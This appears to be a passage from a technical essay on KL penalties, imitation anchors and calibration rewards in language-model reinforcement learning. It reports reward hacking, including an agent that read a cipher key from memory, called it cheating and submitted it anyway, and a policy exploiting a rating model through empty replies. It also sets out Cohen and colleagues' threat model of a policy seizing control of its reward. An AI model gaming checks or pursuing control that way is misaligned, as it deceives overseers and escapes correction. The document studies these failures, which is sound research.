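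This works so well because the designers in the example already have a correct grouping. In free text, someone has to recognise a question or an expression of doubt in all its forms. Asking is also a repair only when the policy lacks the information it asks for. If customers enjoy being consulted and rate needless questions highly, a small penalty on asking would make that flaw in the reward easy to exploit. The selective penalty protects against gaming only outside the group of changes the designers have declared harmless, so they need to trust the reward within that group.

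### Actions the clone never takes

As in Poisoned Doors, reinforcement learning can't strengthen an action that the clone never takes. The formula for the optimum multiplies the clone's probabilities, so an action with probability zero stays at zero for every β. Neural networks rarely give a probability of exactly zero, but reinforcement learning also can't strengthen an action too rare to come up during training.

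Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, study how to prepare a clone for this second stage. They require the clone to give every action at least a fixed fraction γ of the demonstrator's probability. If γ is one tenth, the clone needs at most about ten times as many attempts as the demonstrator to try a particular action.

Ordinary cloning can fail this test completely. In a simple setting with a finite list of situations, the clone copies the recorded frequencies of actions, so it never takes an action it hasn't seen. The paper proves that on some tasks, unless there are enough recordings, at least half the time the clone is missing an action that every near-optimal policy needs. Practice doesn't help such a clone, because it can't learn from its own attempts which action is missing.

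Their remedy is to allow for what the recordings might have missed. Suppose the trainer starts with no view about what the demonstrator does, then works out the average of all the demonstrators that could have produced the data, weighted by how likely each one is. For an action recorded k times among n visits to a situation with A possible actions, this average is

(k + 1)/(n + A).

With 20 recordings of the human who knows the four-value fact and asks 5 per cent of the time, there is a 36 per cent chance that none shows a question. The ordinary clone would then never ask, while the formula gives asking a probability of 1/25, or 4 per cent. With 2,000 recordings, about 100 of them questions, the formula and the ordinary clone give asking almost the same probability.

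The method mixes this average with the ordinary clone. The main theorem shows that, with a suitable mixing weight, the resulting policy's performance guarantee before any reinforcement learning matches the ordinary clone's up to a constant factor. The policy also covers the demonstrator's less common actions with γ of roughly 1/(A + H), ignoring logarithms, where H is the number of steps in the task. A second theorem shows that no method with the same initial performance can achieve a γ much better than 1/A. Adding the same amount of random noise everywhere is worse, because keeping the initial performance requires the noise to shrink as recordings accumulate, even in situations where recordings are still scarce.

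Robots choose from a continuous range of movements, so the trainer can't count actions. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead train many predictors, each on a random resample of the recordings, and measure how much the predictions differ in each situation. They then train the policy to copy the recorded movements with random noise added, using more noise where the predictions differ more.

On 16 simulated household tasks, the ordinary clone succeeded 22 per cent of the time and the new one 24 per cent. Each policy then made 2,000 practice attempts per task, and a second network learned from them to choose the best of several movements the policy proposed. This raised the ordinary clone's success rate to 36 per cent and the new one's to 63 per cent. A clone with uniform noise reached 48 per cent.

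They also trained a real robot arm on ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 practice attempts, the ordinary clone had improved from 3 successes in 20 trials to 5, and the new one from 7 to 13. On a second task, picking up a banana, the ordinary clone improved from 2 to 10 and the new one from 4 to 16. Twenty trials per figure is a small sample, but the direction matches the simulations. In one simulated task, the researchers used separate policies for practising and for proposing movements afterwards. The benefit came from having a wider range of movements to choose from at the end, and practising with the ordinary clone worked just as well.

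This works when a reply is missing because recordings are scarce, but the parcel clerk never says "let me check". If the company has 10,000 saved conversations and counts "let me check" as a third possible reply, the formula gives it a probability of 1/10,003. That is about as rare as the gamed answer in the earlier example, so the standard penalty would be about the same for both. Any gamed answer with the same base probability and a higher score would then beat "let me check" at every β. Schulman's suggestion of writing some demonstrations that express doubt is a better fix here, because it makes the missing behaviour common enough in the base policy to be useful.

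### Whether developers still use the penalty

In recipes published in 2025 and 2026, use of the penalty depends on where the reward comes from. The penalty remains standard when the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, presents it as the typical choice because a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit errors in that reward. Many developers have dropped the penalty when a program can check the outcome, for example by running tests on code.

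*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the large language model of that name, removes the penalty from the stage that trains reasoning, to speed up improvement. Lambert reports that Moonshot's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have no penalty and no reference policy. For small agents that work by typing commands in a terminal, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) set β to zero in *Tmax*, and *Terminal-RSI* (October 2026) also trains without the penalty.

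Lambert, who worked on Tmax, says that a small penalty made its training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. He gives two broader reasons for the change. First, checkable rewards are much harder to exploit than reward models, so the penalty has less exploitation to prevent. Second, in long tasks with many tool calls, the more urgent problem is that delays and rounding errors can make the policy that generates the attempts differ from the one the trainer is updating. New methods limit this difference instead. Tmax, for example, ignores tokens to which the two policies give very different probabilities.

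These limits don't replace an anchor to human behaviour. The policy that generates attempts is updated throughout training, so limiting the distance from it restricts each step but does not limit the total distance from the clone, which can become large after several hundred small steps.

Without the penalty (β = 0), the objective makes no reference to the base policy, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* warns that this allows the model to forget what it knew. GLM-5's developers found that training for one goal after another eroded earlier abilities, so they added a final stage in which the model generates responses and learns to match the probabilities of its own earlier versions. This stage uses much the same calculation as the KL penalty, with those versions as the reference, so it restores part of the penalty they had removed. Lambert says, however, that reinforcement learning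 tends to find solutions near its starting point even without a penalty, because it learns from the policy's own attempts.

Other developers have kept the penalty. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) used a coefficient of 0.1 in almost all its applications. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that training without a penalty was unstable when the attempts came from out-of-date versions of the policy, and that a very small coefficient, 0.005, stabilised it. When the attempts came from the current version, lower coefficients gave higher scores on mathematics problems.

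They also found that some software that appears to include the penalty doesn't apply it correctly. Trainers can't compute the KL divergence exactly, so they estimate it from sampled text, most simply by log(π/π₀) for each token. Subtracting this estimate from the reward gives the policy the right correction on average, but adding it to the training loss and differentiating it gives an average correction of zero. Because the probabilities always sum to one, the downward pushes on sampled tokens cancel out over many samples and leave only noise. A popular, more elaborate estimate in the loss does hold the policy near the base, but it optimises something other than the stated objective. In the researchers' tests, it was stable but scored consistently lower than the correct version. A recipe's stated β therefore doesn't reliably indicate how strongly the recipe holds the policy near the base.

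Without the penalty, protection against gaming has to come mainly from the reward. Ivison and colleagues checked their 14,601 automatically generated tasks with another language model, which flagged 76 per cent as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution. Repairing the tests raised the trained agent's score from 27.3 to 29.6 per cent on one benchmark, and from 59.8 to 65.6 per cent on an easier one. A light check of the finished agent still found two clear cases of gaming. In one, the agent was supposed to recover a secret key by breaking a cipher. Instead, it read the key from the program's memory, wrote that this was cheating and needed fixing, and submitted it anyway. The benchmark's tests caught both attempts, so they scored zero. The researchers didn't run the same check on an agent trained with a penalty, so it is unclear whether a penalty would have helped.

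## The objection that a model of human behaviour is an unsafe anchor

The penalty measures how far a policy has moved from the clone, but the designers care about how far it has moved from the human. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that using the clone as a stand-in for the human is dangerous even when the clone is very good. On their account, a capable reward-seeking policy can stay close to the clone while doing things no human in the recordings would do, and collecting more recordings barely helps.

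### Close to the clone, far from the human

The paper's simplest example has two outcomes. A human never takes a certain action, and the clone takes it once in 1,000 times. Cloning minimises a divergence averaged over the human's actions, which here is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, so the clone is nearly perfect by that measure. If the new policy is identical to the clone, its penalty is zero, but its KL divergence from the human is infinite because it sometimes takes an action the human never takes.

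KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two houses each within a mile of the church must be within two miles of each other. However small the permitted divergence from the clone, the human and the new policy can both be within it and still be infinitely far apart in the direction that matters for safety.

The infinite divergence overstates the problem here, because the new policy takes the action only once in 1,000 times. But reinforcement learning can raise that frequency. A policy that always takes the action has a moderate divergence from the clone of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, even though the human would never take it. The objection is therefore compatible with Cohen and Hutter's defence of pure imitation, because a clone seldom takes such actions unless reinforcement learning rewards them and makes them more frequent.

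### An event with no precedent

Suppose the parcel company fine-tunes its clone of the clerk on customers' ratings, and customers give five stars to anyone who promises them a refund. The clerk never promised a refund in 10,000 conversations, but the company then opens a third depot.

All the recordings come from before the third depot opens, so none of them contradicts the hypothesis that the clerk behaves normally until the opening and then promises everybody a refund. The hypothesis is implausible, but a careful predictor can't give it a probability of zero. If the predictor gives it one in a million, a policy that starts promising refunds on that day has a divergence from the predictor of at most ln 1,000,000, about 13.8 nats, in total over all its later conversations, provided the predictor treats them as one continuous history.

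The total stays so low because the predictor updates on the policy's own actions. The first few promises are very improbable, but each one counts as evidence for the silly hypothesis, and soon the predictor assigns nearly all its probability to refunds. This is the same self-delusion as in the example of the prize and the frog. If the predictor learned only from what the clerk did, the policy could incur up to 13.8 nats at every step.

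### The bound

Cohen and colleagues make this precise for an imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that treats every computer program as a hypothesis. A program of length ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. Programs that predict the recorded human behaviour well then gain weight. The imitator's prediction, written ξ, is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. No computer can carry out this method exactly, so the result describes an idealised imitator.

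Take any program that imitates the human, and edit it as follows. If a certain event E has happened, the program stops imitating and searches for a policy whose expected reward exceeds some target v. The edit makes the program longer by at most Δ bits, so the edited version starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Until E happens, the two make identical predictions, and no quantity of data can change the ratio between them. The same edit works for every program in the mixture. When E happens for the first time, the edited programs therefore hold at least about 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least that fraction of the probability that the reward-seeking policy π gives it. It follows that

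KL(π‖ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits,

where K stands for the length of the shortest program that computes something. (Multiplying by 0.693 converts bits to nats.) U is the function that scores a whole history, and adding up rewards takes very little code. K(E) is small if the event is easy to describe. The third term concerns the product of v and the probability that the model gave to the history so far, which the search needs in order to know when to stop. The constant d covers the code for the search itself.

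The target v can be anything below the highest reward the agent expects to be possible. The divergence is measured over every action from E until the end, for whichever observations make it largest. The number of recordings doesn't appear. The third term does depend on the history, but if v is chosen to make the product a round number, the term grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the history's length.

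The policy can also copy the clone without penalty until something unprecedented happens, and it will then still have its whole allowance for departing from the clone.

The theorem shows only that near-maximal reward is available at a limited divergence, and leaves open whether that is bad. To argue that it is, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments, including some of their own, that the surest way to keep a reward near its maximum is to seize control of whatever produces it. The theorem is no cause for concern in tasks where seizing control is impossible or the reward is a good one.

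Training may also fail to find a policy that exists. If Δ is 1,000 bits, the clone would produce the behaviour about once in 2^1000 attempts, so trial and error would never find the whole behaviour at once. The same obstacle kept the parcel clone from learning to say "let me check". It matters much less for an agent that can plan, which can work out that a strategy would succeed before trying it. Cohen and colleagues assume such an agent, and they said in 2024 that existing systems were too weak to show the failure in full.

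### More data and longer lives

More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before. This happens very slowly, because new ones arise as time passes. For example, "this is step T" describes an event that has never happened before, and the description takes at most about log₂ T + 2 log₂ log₂ T bits, plus a constant. Going from a million recorded steps to a trillion therefore raises this bound by only about 22 bits, or 15 nats.

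A patient policy could do better by waiting for a rounder number. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. But that event may come after the agent's life ends, so the result's practical importance depends on how often the world itself produces simple novelties. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

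The bound applies to the total divergence over a lifetime, while developers often think in averages per token. Cohen and colleagues call d small without estimating it. Suppose all the terms together come to 1,000 bits, the size of 125 characters of code. That is 693 nats, far more than any developer would tolerate in one reply. But a policy allowed an average of 0.01 nats per token accumulates that much in about 69,000 tokens, which a software agent can produce in one long task.

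The penalised objective, which applies a fixed penalty per nat of divergence, has the same weakness. With β at 1, if a switch adds 693 nats of divergence once and gains 0.1 in reward at every later step, the extra reward offsets the penalty after 6,930 steps. Raising β tenfold only delays this to 69,300 steps. All of this assumes one unbroken history. An assistant whose context starts afresh with each customer would incur the divergence again in each conversation, so a limit on total divergence per conversation would constrain it more than a limit spread over a lifetime.

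### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote the student's side of a conversation and also served as the teacher's base policy. A small network learned to adjust the probabilities of the teacher's words. After each student reply, a separate model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

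The researchers first tried the usual penalty, with a fixed coefficient per unit of divergence, and couldn't find a value that worked. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was negligible in comparison, and a coefficient large enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning anything. They then designed the network so that its total divergence from Mixtral over an episode could not exceed a fixed limit of either 10 or 20 nats.

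With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student did the same, and the rating model scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty replies use hardly any tokens, so many fit into one transcript. The policy even switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more. It used much of its budget in the first few turns, and from then on Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue. With 10 nats, the policy used nearly all its budget to produce silence, but did so less reliably.

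The researchers had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat policy | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat policy | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy against the 20-nat policy | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

They then doubled the episode length without changing the total budget. This halved the average allowance per token but did not make the teacher behave more normally. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because more of each transcript came after the switch.

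Cohen and colleagues argue that the silent teacher is further from human teachers than from Mixtral. A behaviour within 10 nats of a model must have a probability of roughly 1 in 22,000 or more under that model. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly gives no answer to a student apologising for the bother. Their guess seems right to me, but nobody measured how often this happens.

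The experiment supports two steps of the argument. A predictive model does give some probability to simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show, and reinforcement learning can find that behaviour and make it more common. The experiment didn't test whether there is usually a simple way to get near-maximal reward, because silence is simple whether or not it is rewarded. It also didn't include an unprecedented event or vary how much text the base model had learned from, so only the theorem supports the claim about the amount of data. The researchers ran the 20-nat version three times and the 10-nat version four times, discarding one run in which the policy earned much less reward than in the others. The reward was also badly flawed, since the teacher gained reward from every extra reply.

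Both budgets would have been more than enough to repair calibration, which took only about 1.9 nats in the four-value example. But 10 nats was also enough to allow the silent teacher.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the penalty but replacing the base policy, an ordinary clone, with the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). At each step, the imitator works as follows.

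1. Rank the hypotheses about the human by their current weight.
2. Keep each hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
4. Ask the human with whatever probability is left over.

Suppose there are three hypotheses about the parcel clerk on the day the third depot opens, and α is 0.2.

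| | Weight | "North" | "South" | Promises a refund | Asks the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 0% | – |
| Hypothesis B | 0.3 | 40% | 50% | 10% | – |
| Hypothesis C | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian clone | – | 42% | 45% | 13% | – |
| Cautious imitator | – | 40% | 50% | 0% | 10% |

The imitator drops C because its weight is below a fifth of the total. If A is true, the clerk never promises refunds and neither does the imitator, so no policy with a finite penalty ever promises one. If α were 0.05, the imitator would also keep C, which would make every minimum zero, and the imitator would only ask.

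The guarantee follows in one line. As long as the true hypothesis is among those kept, the imitator's probability for each action is no higher than the human's. Lowering the base policy's probabilities can only raise the divergence from it, so

KL(π‖imitator) ≥ KL(π‖human),

and a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is within 10 nats of the human. If α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's starting weight, the imitator keeps that hypothesis at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator updates its weights only on actions the human took, which avoids the self-delusion that made the refund policy so cheap.

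This gives the same protection as anchoring to the human directly. The policy will never take actions that the human never takes, but it can still take rare ones more often. If the human causes an accident once in a billion times, a policy within 10 nats of the human could cause it about 52 per cent of the time.

The imitator asks less often as it learns. Let θ be its probability of asking at a given step. The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

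|A| α^(−3) (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the true hypothesis's starting weight. A finite sum still allows it to go on asking for ever at a falling rate. Asking with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy the condition, for example, and would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. As a forecast the bound is useless, because with two actions, w of 1/1,000 and α of 1/100,000 it comes to about 5 × 10¹⁹.

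A toy simulation went much better. The demonstrator was a travel agent choosing kinds of restaurant for three fussy clients, and the imitator considered 531,441 possible patterns of choice. In 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which included a client request, it consulted the agent 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. However, the imitator's list included the true pattern, as the theorems require. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that this assumption will often be unrealistic for a real person, and that they have no general advice on estimating w, which the designers need to choose α.

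The parcel clerk never says "let me check", so a guarantee that the policy never takes actions the clerk doesn't take also stops it from saying this. The only remaining remedy for miscalibration is to hand the customer over to the clerk. Cohen and colleagues let the policy decline to choose an action, and leave the designers to decide what declining should score. They mention a score of zero, which would push the policy to act whenever it can. If declining scored 0.9 instead, like asking in the four-value example, the policy would have a reason to refer every question it couldn't answer. They don't pursue this, and for the parcel company it would mean referring everyone who wants to know where a parcel is.

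### Versions that could run

Cohen and colleagues couldn't test their remedy because they knew of no practical way to approximate the imitator. The hard part is finding all the plausible hypotheses. They think it may be a step in the right direction to train several models and take the lowest probability that any of them gives. But they hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless someone can argue strongly that the models cover every possibility that matters. Ten networks trained on the same conversations might well agree about the third depot because the data contains no example of one.

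*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method of this general kind that can be run. It draws a response from one of several models at random and checks the probability that every model gives it. The method is more likely to accept the response if even the models that give it the lowest probabilities still give it a fair one, and it abstains after R failed attempts. The risk of an unsafe response is then at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The designers choose s but don't need to know which models are the safest. With s and R both set to 1, the method returns each response with exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it, which is the cautious imitator's rule applied to whole responses.

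In a test of consensus sampling with 30 image prompts, one of the three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and it never abstained when allowed four attempts. But the other two sources were the same model, so they agreed completely. Separately trained language models may give almost no probability to each other's exact wording, especially in long texts, and the method would then nearly always abstain. Consensus sampling also chooses outputs from finished models, and Kalai, Kalai and Zamir don't test it as an anchor for reinforcement learning.

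*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies similar caution to a separate safety check, which bounds the probability of harm by searching for a plausible hypothesis that assigns harm a high probability. This check also needs a good approximation to the hypotheses' weights.

Another line of work avoids those weights. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent assumes that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The paper proves that in general an agent must either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn, both the rate of asking and the total added risk can fall toward zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025)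 extends this to earning reward in a world that never resets. Its bound weakens quickly as describing a situation requires more numbers. With n numbers, halving the average loss per step takes 2^(2n+2) times as many steps, which is 16 times when n is 1 and about 4 million times when n is 10.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) drop the penalty toward human behaviour and instead make the agent cautious through Solomonoff induction, which gives some probability to every computable hypothesis. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent begins by believing that rewards as low as −L are possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has much more to lose than to gain from trying anything new. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below. If L is 999, a one-in-500 chance that every future reward will be −L is enough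 to make it do so.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough, the agent's own planning never brings about a given simple event before a mentor has done so. The agent also hands control to mentors at random, less and less often, and learns to do about as well as the best of them. The L needed for this protection doubles with every extra bit in the event's description, and the agent avoids useful novelties as well as dangerous ones. Like the cautious imitator, the agent is still theoretical. Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments, and no computer could run the exact version.

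## The proposal to reward calibrated uncertainty directly

Gao's proposal works only if the reward penalizes unwarranted confidence. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else does not, because a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting uncertainty. Such a reward would not train the parcel company's clone to say "let me check".

### Grading that rewards guessing

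Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing beats abstaining under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Abstaining always scores zero, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being marked right. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine grade this way. In the tenth, a language model scores each response from 1 to 10, following instructions that may still rank "I don't know" below a fair response with invented facts. Developers choose data and training methods partly by these scores, so Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination will change much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

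In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested their remedy, a stated penalty for mistakes, on four leading models using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The net score in the table counts each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as −1.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Net score, penalty stated | Net score with safeguard |
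|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered accuracy but raised the net score for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Even without the safeguard, stating the penalty in the question raised GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18, so the model could already adjust its caution to some extent. But when the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than refusing every question.

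### Where the threshold comes from

Let a right answer score 1, a wrong one −λ and an abstention 0. A policy with probability p of being right expects

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

from answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The result goes back to C. K. Chow's work in 1970 on when a recognition system should decline to classify something.

If λ is 3, the threshold is 75 per cent. A policy that is right 80 per cent of the time scores an average of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points per answer, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. The parcel clone, which is right half the time, would lose an average of one point per answer. If λ is zero, the threshold is also zero, and this is the grading that rewards guessing.

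Someone has to choose λ, and no single value suits every question. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. Training can avoid this choice by having the model state the probability that its answer is correct, which each user can compare with their own threshold. The reward must then be highest, on average, when the model states the true probability.

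### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Let q be the confidence the model outputs, and let y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A proper scoring rule is one whose expected score is best when q equals the true probability p that the answer is right. The rule is strictly proper if no other q gives an equally good expected score.

Some natural rules fail this test. If the penalty is |q − y|, the distance between the model's confidence and the outcome, the expected penalty is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 −2p). This is linear in q and decreases as q rises whenever p > 1/2, so a model with a 60 per cent chance of being right minimises its expected penalty by reporting 100 per cent confidence.

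The Brier score squares the distance. The expected loss becomes

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p. For the parcel clone, the average loss is 0.25 when it states 50 per cent and about 0.45 when it states 95 per cent.

The Brier score and the abstention threshold are closely related, as Wu and colleagues show. Rescale the rule for each threshold t so that a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. The policy still gains by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds t. Now let a program answer whenever the stated confidence q is at least t, and average the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right answer earns q from the thresholds at which the program answers and q − q² from the others, or 2q − q² in total. A wrong answer earns −q + q − q², or −q². Both results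 equal

y − (q − y)²,

which is one point for being right, minus the Brier loss. Training on this reward therefore prepares the model for every threshold at once.

The point for being right is necessary because, if the Brier penalty were the whole reward, the model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state zero confidence and lose nothing. An answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right, given with 70 per cent confidence, would lose 0.21 on average. With the point included, an answer that has probability p of being right, and is given with confidence p, earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so answers more likely to be right earn more.

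The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but its losses have no upper limit, so even with a point added for correctness, a model can score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer. An honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer earns zero. The deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65 per cent.

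### Training with calibration rewards

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved these properties and trained a model on the combined reward, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and then states a confidence. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, a raw 7-billion-parameter language model, and used no KL penalty.

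One set of questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer requires combining two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They grouped answers by stated confidence and measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

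| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

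On mathematics problems, training with the calibration reward gave a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the correctness reward, at almost the same accuracy. A separate confidence model did equally well on these problems, but it requires training and running a second large network.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the instruction to think about uncertainty. Giving that instruction to the model trained only for correctness lowered its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the model trained with the calibration reward raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09.

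In the mathematics experiment, Damani and colleagues also tried cloning 500 examples of another model's uncertainty analysis first. This gave the lowest calibration errors, but accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 50.9 to 43.8 per cent, which they tentatively attribute to forgetting. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar question sets is still large. On those sets, the model often gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right, so its confidences added up to more than one.

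Wu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on mathematics with the same reward, and presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave 36 per cent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.56, and the new reward gave 39.5 per cent and 0.18. (They used a smoothed version of the calibration error.)

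In their headline comparison with GPT-5, they measured how much abstaining improves the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, averaged over all thresholds and expressed as a logarithm. One version of their small model scored 0.806 and GPT-5 scored 0.207. If the logarithms are natural, abstaining multiplied the ratio by about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 answered 68 per cent of the problems correctly, against 38.5 per cent for that version of the small model. The small model was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, but it was not better calibrated, since its calibration error was slightly higher than GPT-5's.

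Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers to other subjects. Their evidence is a test on SimpleQA, where the small model trained on mathematics had a calibration error of 0.46, down from 0.82 before training. Gemini 2.5 Pro had about the same error, but the small model got only 6 per cent of the questions right. Its confidence was informative, since it was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 70 per cent of the time, but it was still far too high to use as a probability.

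They also tried to score separate claims within a response, which bears on Schulman's problem of long answers that mix true and false statements. The model gave a confidence for each step of a solution, but the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. Multiplying the confidences together worked poorly for individual steps. Ten steps at 80 per cent give 11 per cent overall, which is reasonable for a wrong solution even if every step is overconfident. Using the lowest confidence instead rewarded the model for identifying its weakest step, and the calibration error for claims fell from 0.46 before training to 0.26.

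### How a penalty for mistakes can teach refusal

Instead of having a model state its confidence, we could train it to abstain directly by letting it choose "I don't know", penalising wrong answers and keeping the usual KL penalty. This is simpler, but Che, Yuan and colleagues proved in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (August 2026) that it can drive a model to refuse nearly everything.

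Suppose the policy answers a question with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is a number that the network computes and training changes. If answering earns m = (1 + λ)p − λ points on average, the expected reward is σ(v)m. Its slope with respect to v is σ(v)(1 − σ(v))m, which is close to zero when the policy almost always or almost never answers.

The penalty has the same factor. Let v₀ be the base policy's value. Differentiating the KL divergence with respect to the probability of answering gives the difference in log-odds, v − v₀, so the chain rule gives

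d/dv KL = σ′(v)(v − v₀).

The full gradient with respect to v is therefore σ′(v)[m − β(v − v₀)]. The factor σ′(v) is 0.25 at an answer rate of one half and about 0.001 at a rate of one in 1,000. For the same m and the same distance from v₀, both the reward term and the penalty term are about 250 times smaller at the lower rate, so the penalty does little to restore the base policy's behaviour once the model has moved far from it.

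This alone would only slow training. If every question had its own v, training would settle at v₀ + m/β. When β is small, this value gives the right decision on every question that is not too close to the threshold. Che and colleagues identify three conditions that together cause the collapse, and removing any one of them prevents it in the class of policies they analyse.

1. Abstaining is an action that the policy chooses during training.
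2. All questions share one readout of limited range, so a change made for one question also moves the others.
3. Answering every question loses points on average.

For example, suppose λ is 4.5, which puts the threshold at about 82 per cent. The model has a 90 per cent chance of being right on half the questions and a 20 per cent chance on the rest. On average, answering an easy question gains 0.45 points and answering a hard one loses 3.4, so answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question. The fastest way to improve is to lower v for all questions, which stops the model from answering the easy ones as well as the hard ones. By the time the easy questions would raise v again, σ′ is close to zero.

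In a simulation with these numbers, the best policy answered 47 per cent of questions, but the trained policy answered none, even though its internal signal separated the two kinds fairly well. When λ was 1, answering everything gained points on average, and the trained policy did not collapse.

A developer could easily miss the problem because the training curve looks like steady improvement. The average reward starts below zero and rises toward it, and after t steps the remaining gap is roughly proportional to 1/t.

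The penalty would have to be much stronger than usual to stop total refusal from beating the base policy. If the base policy answers 88 per cent of questions of both kinds, refusing everything has a KL divergence from it of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1 nats. Refusing everything saves 1.3 points in the example, so it beats the base policy for any β below about 0.6. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range. Reversing the divergence, so that it averages over the base policy's actions as cloning does, would make the penalty grow without limit as answering became rarer, and would keep the answer rate above some minimum.

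### Tests at two sizes

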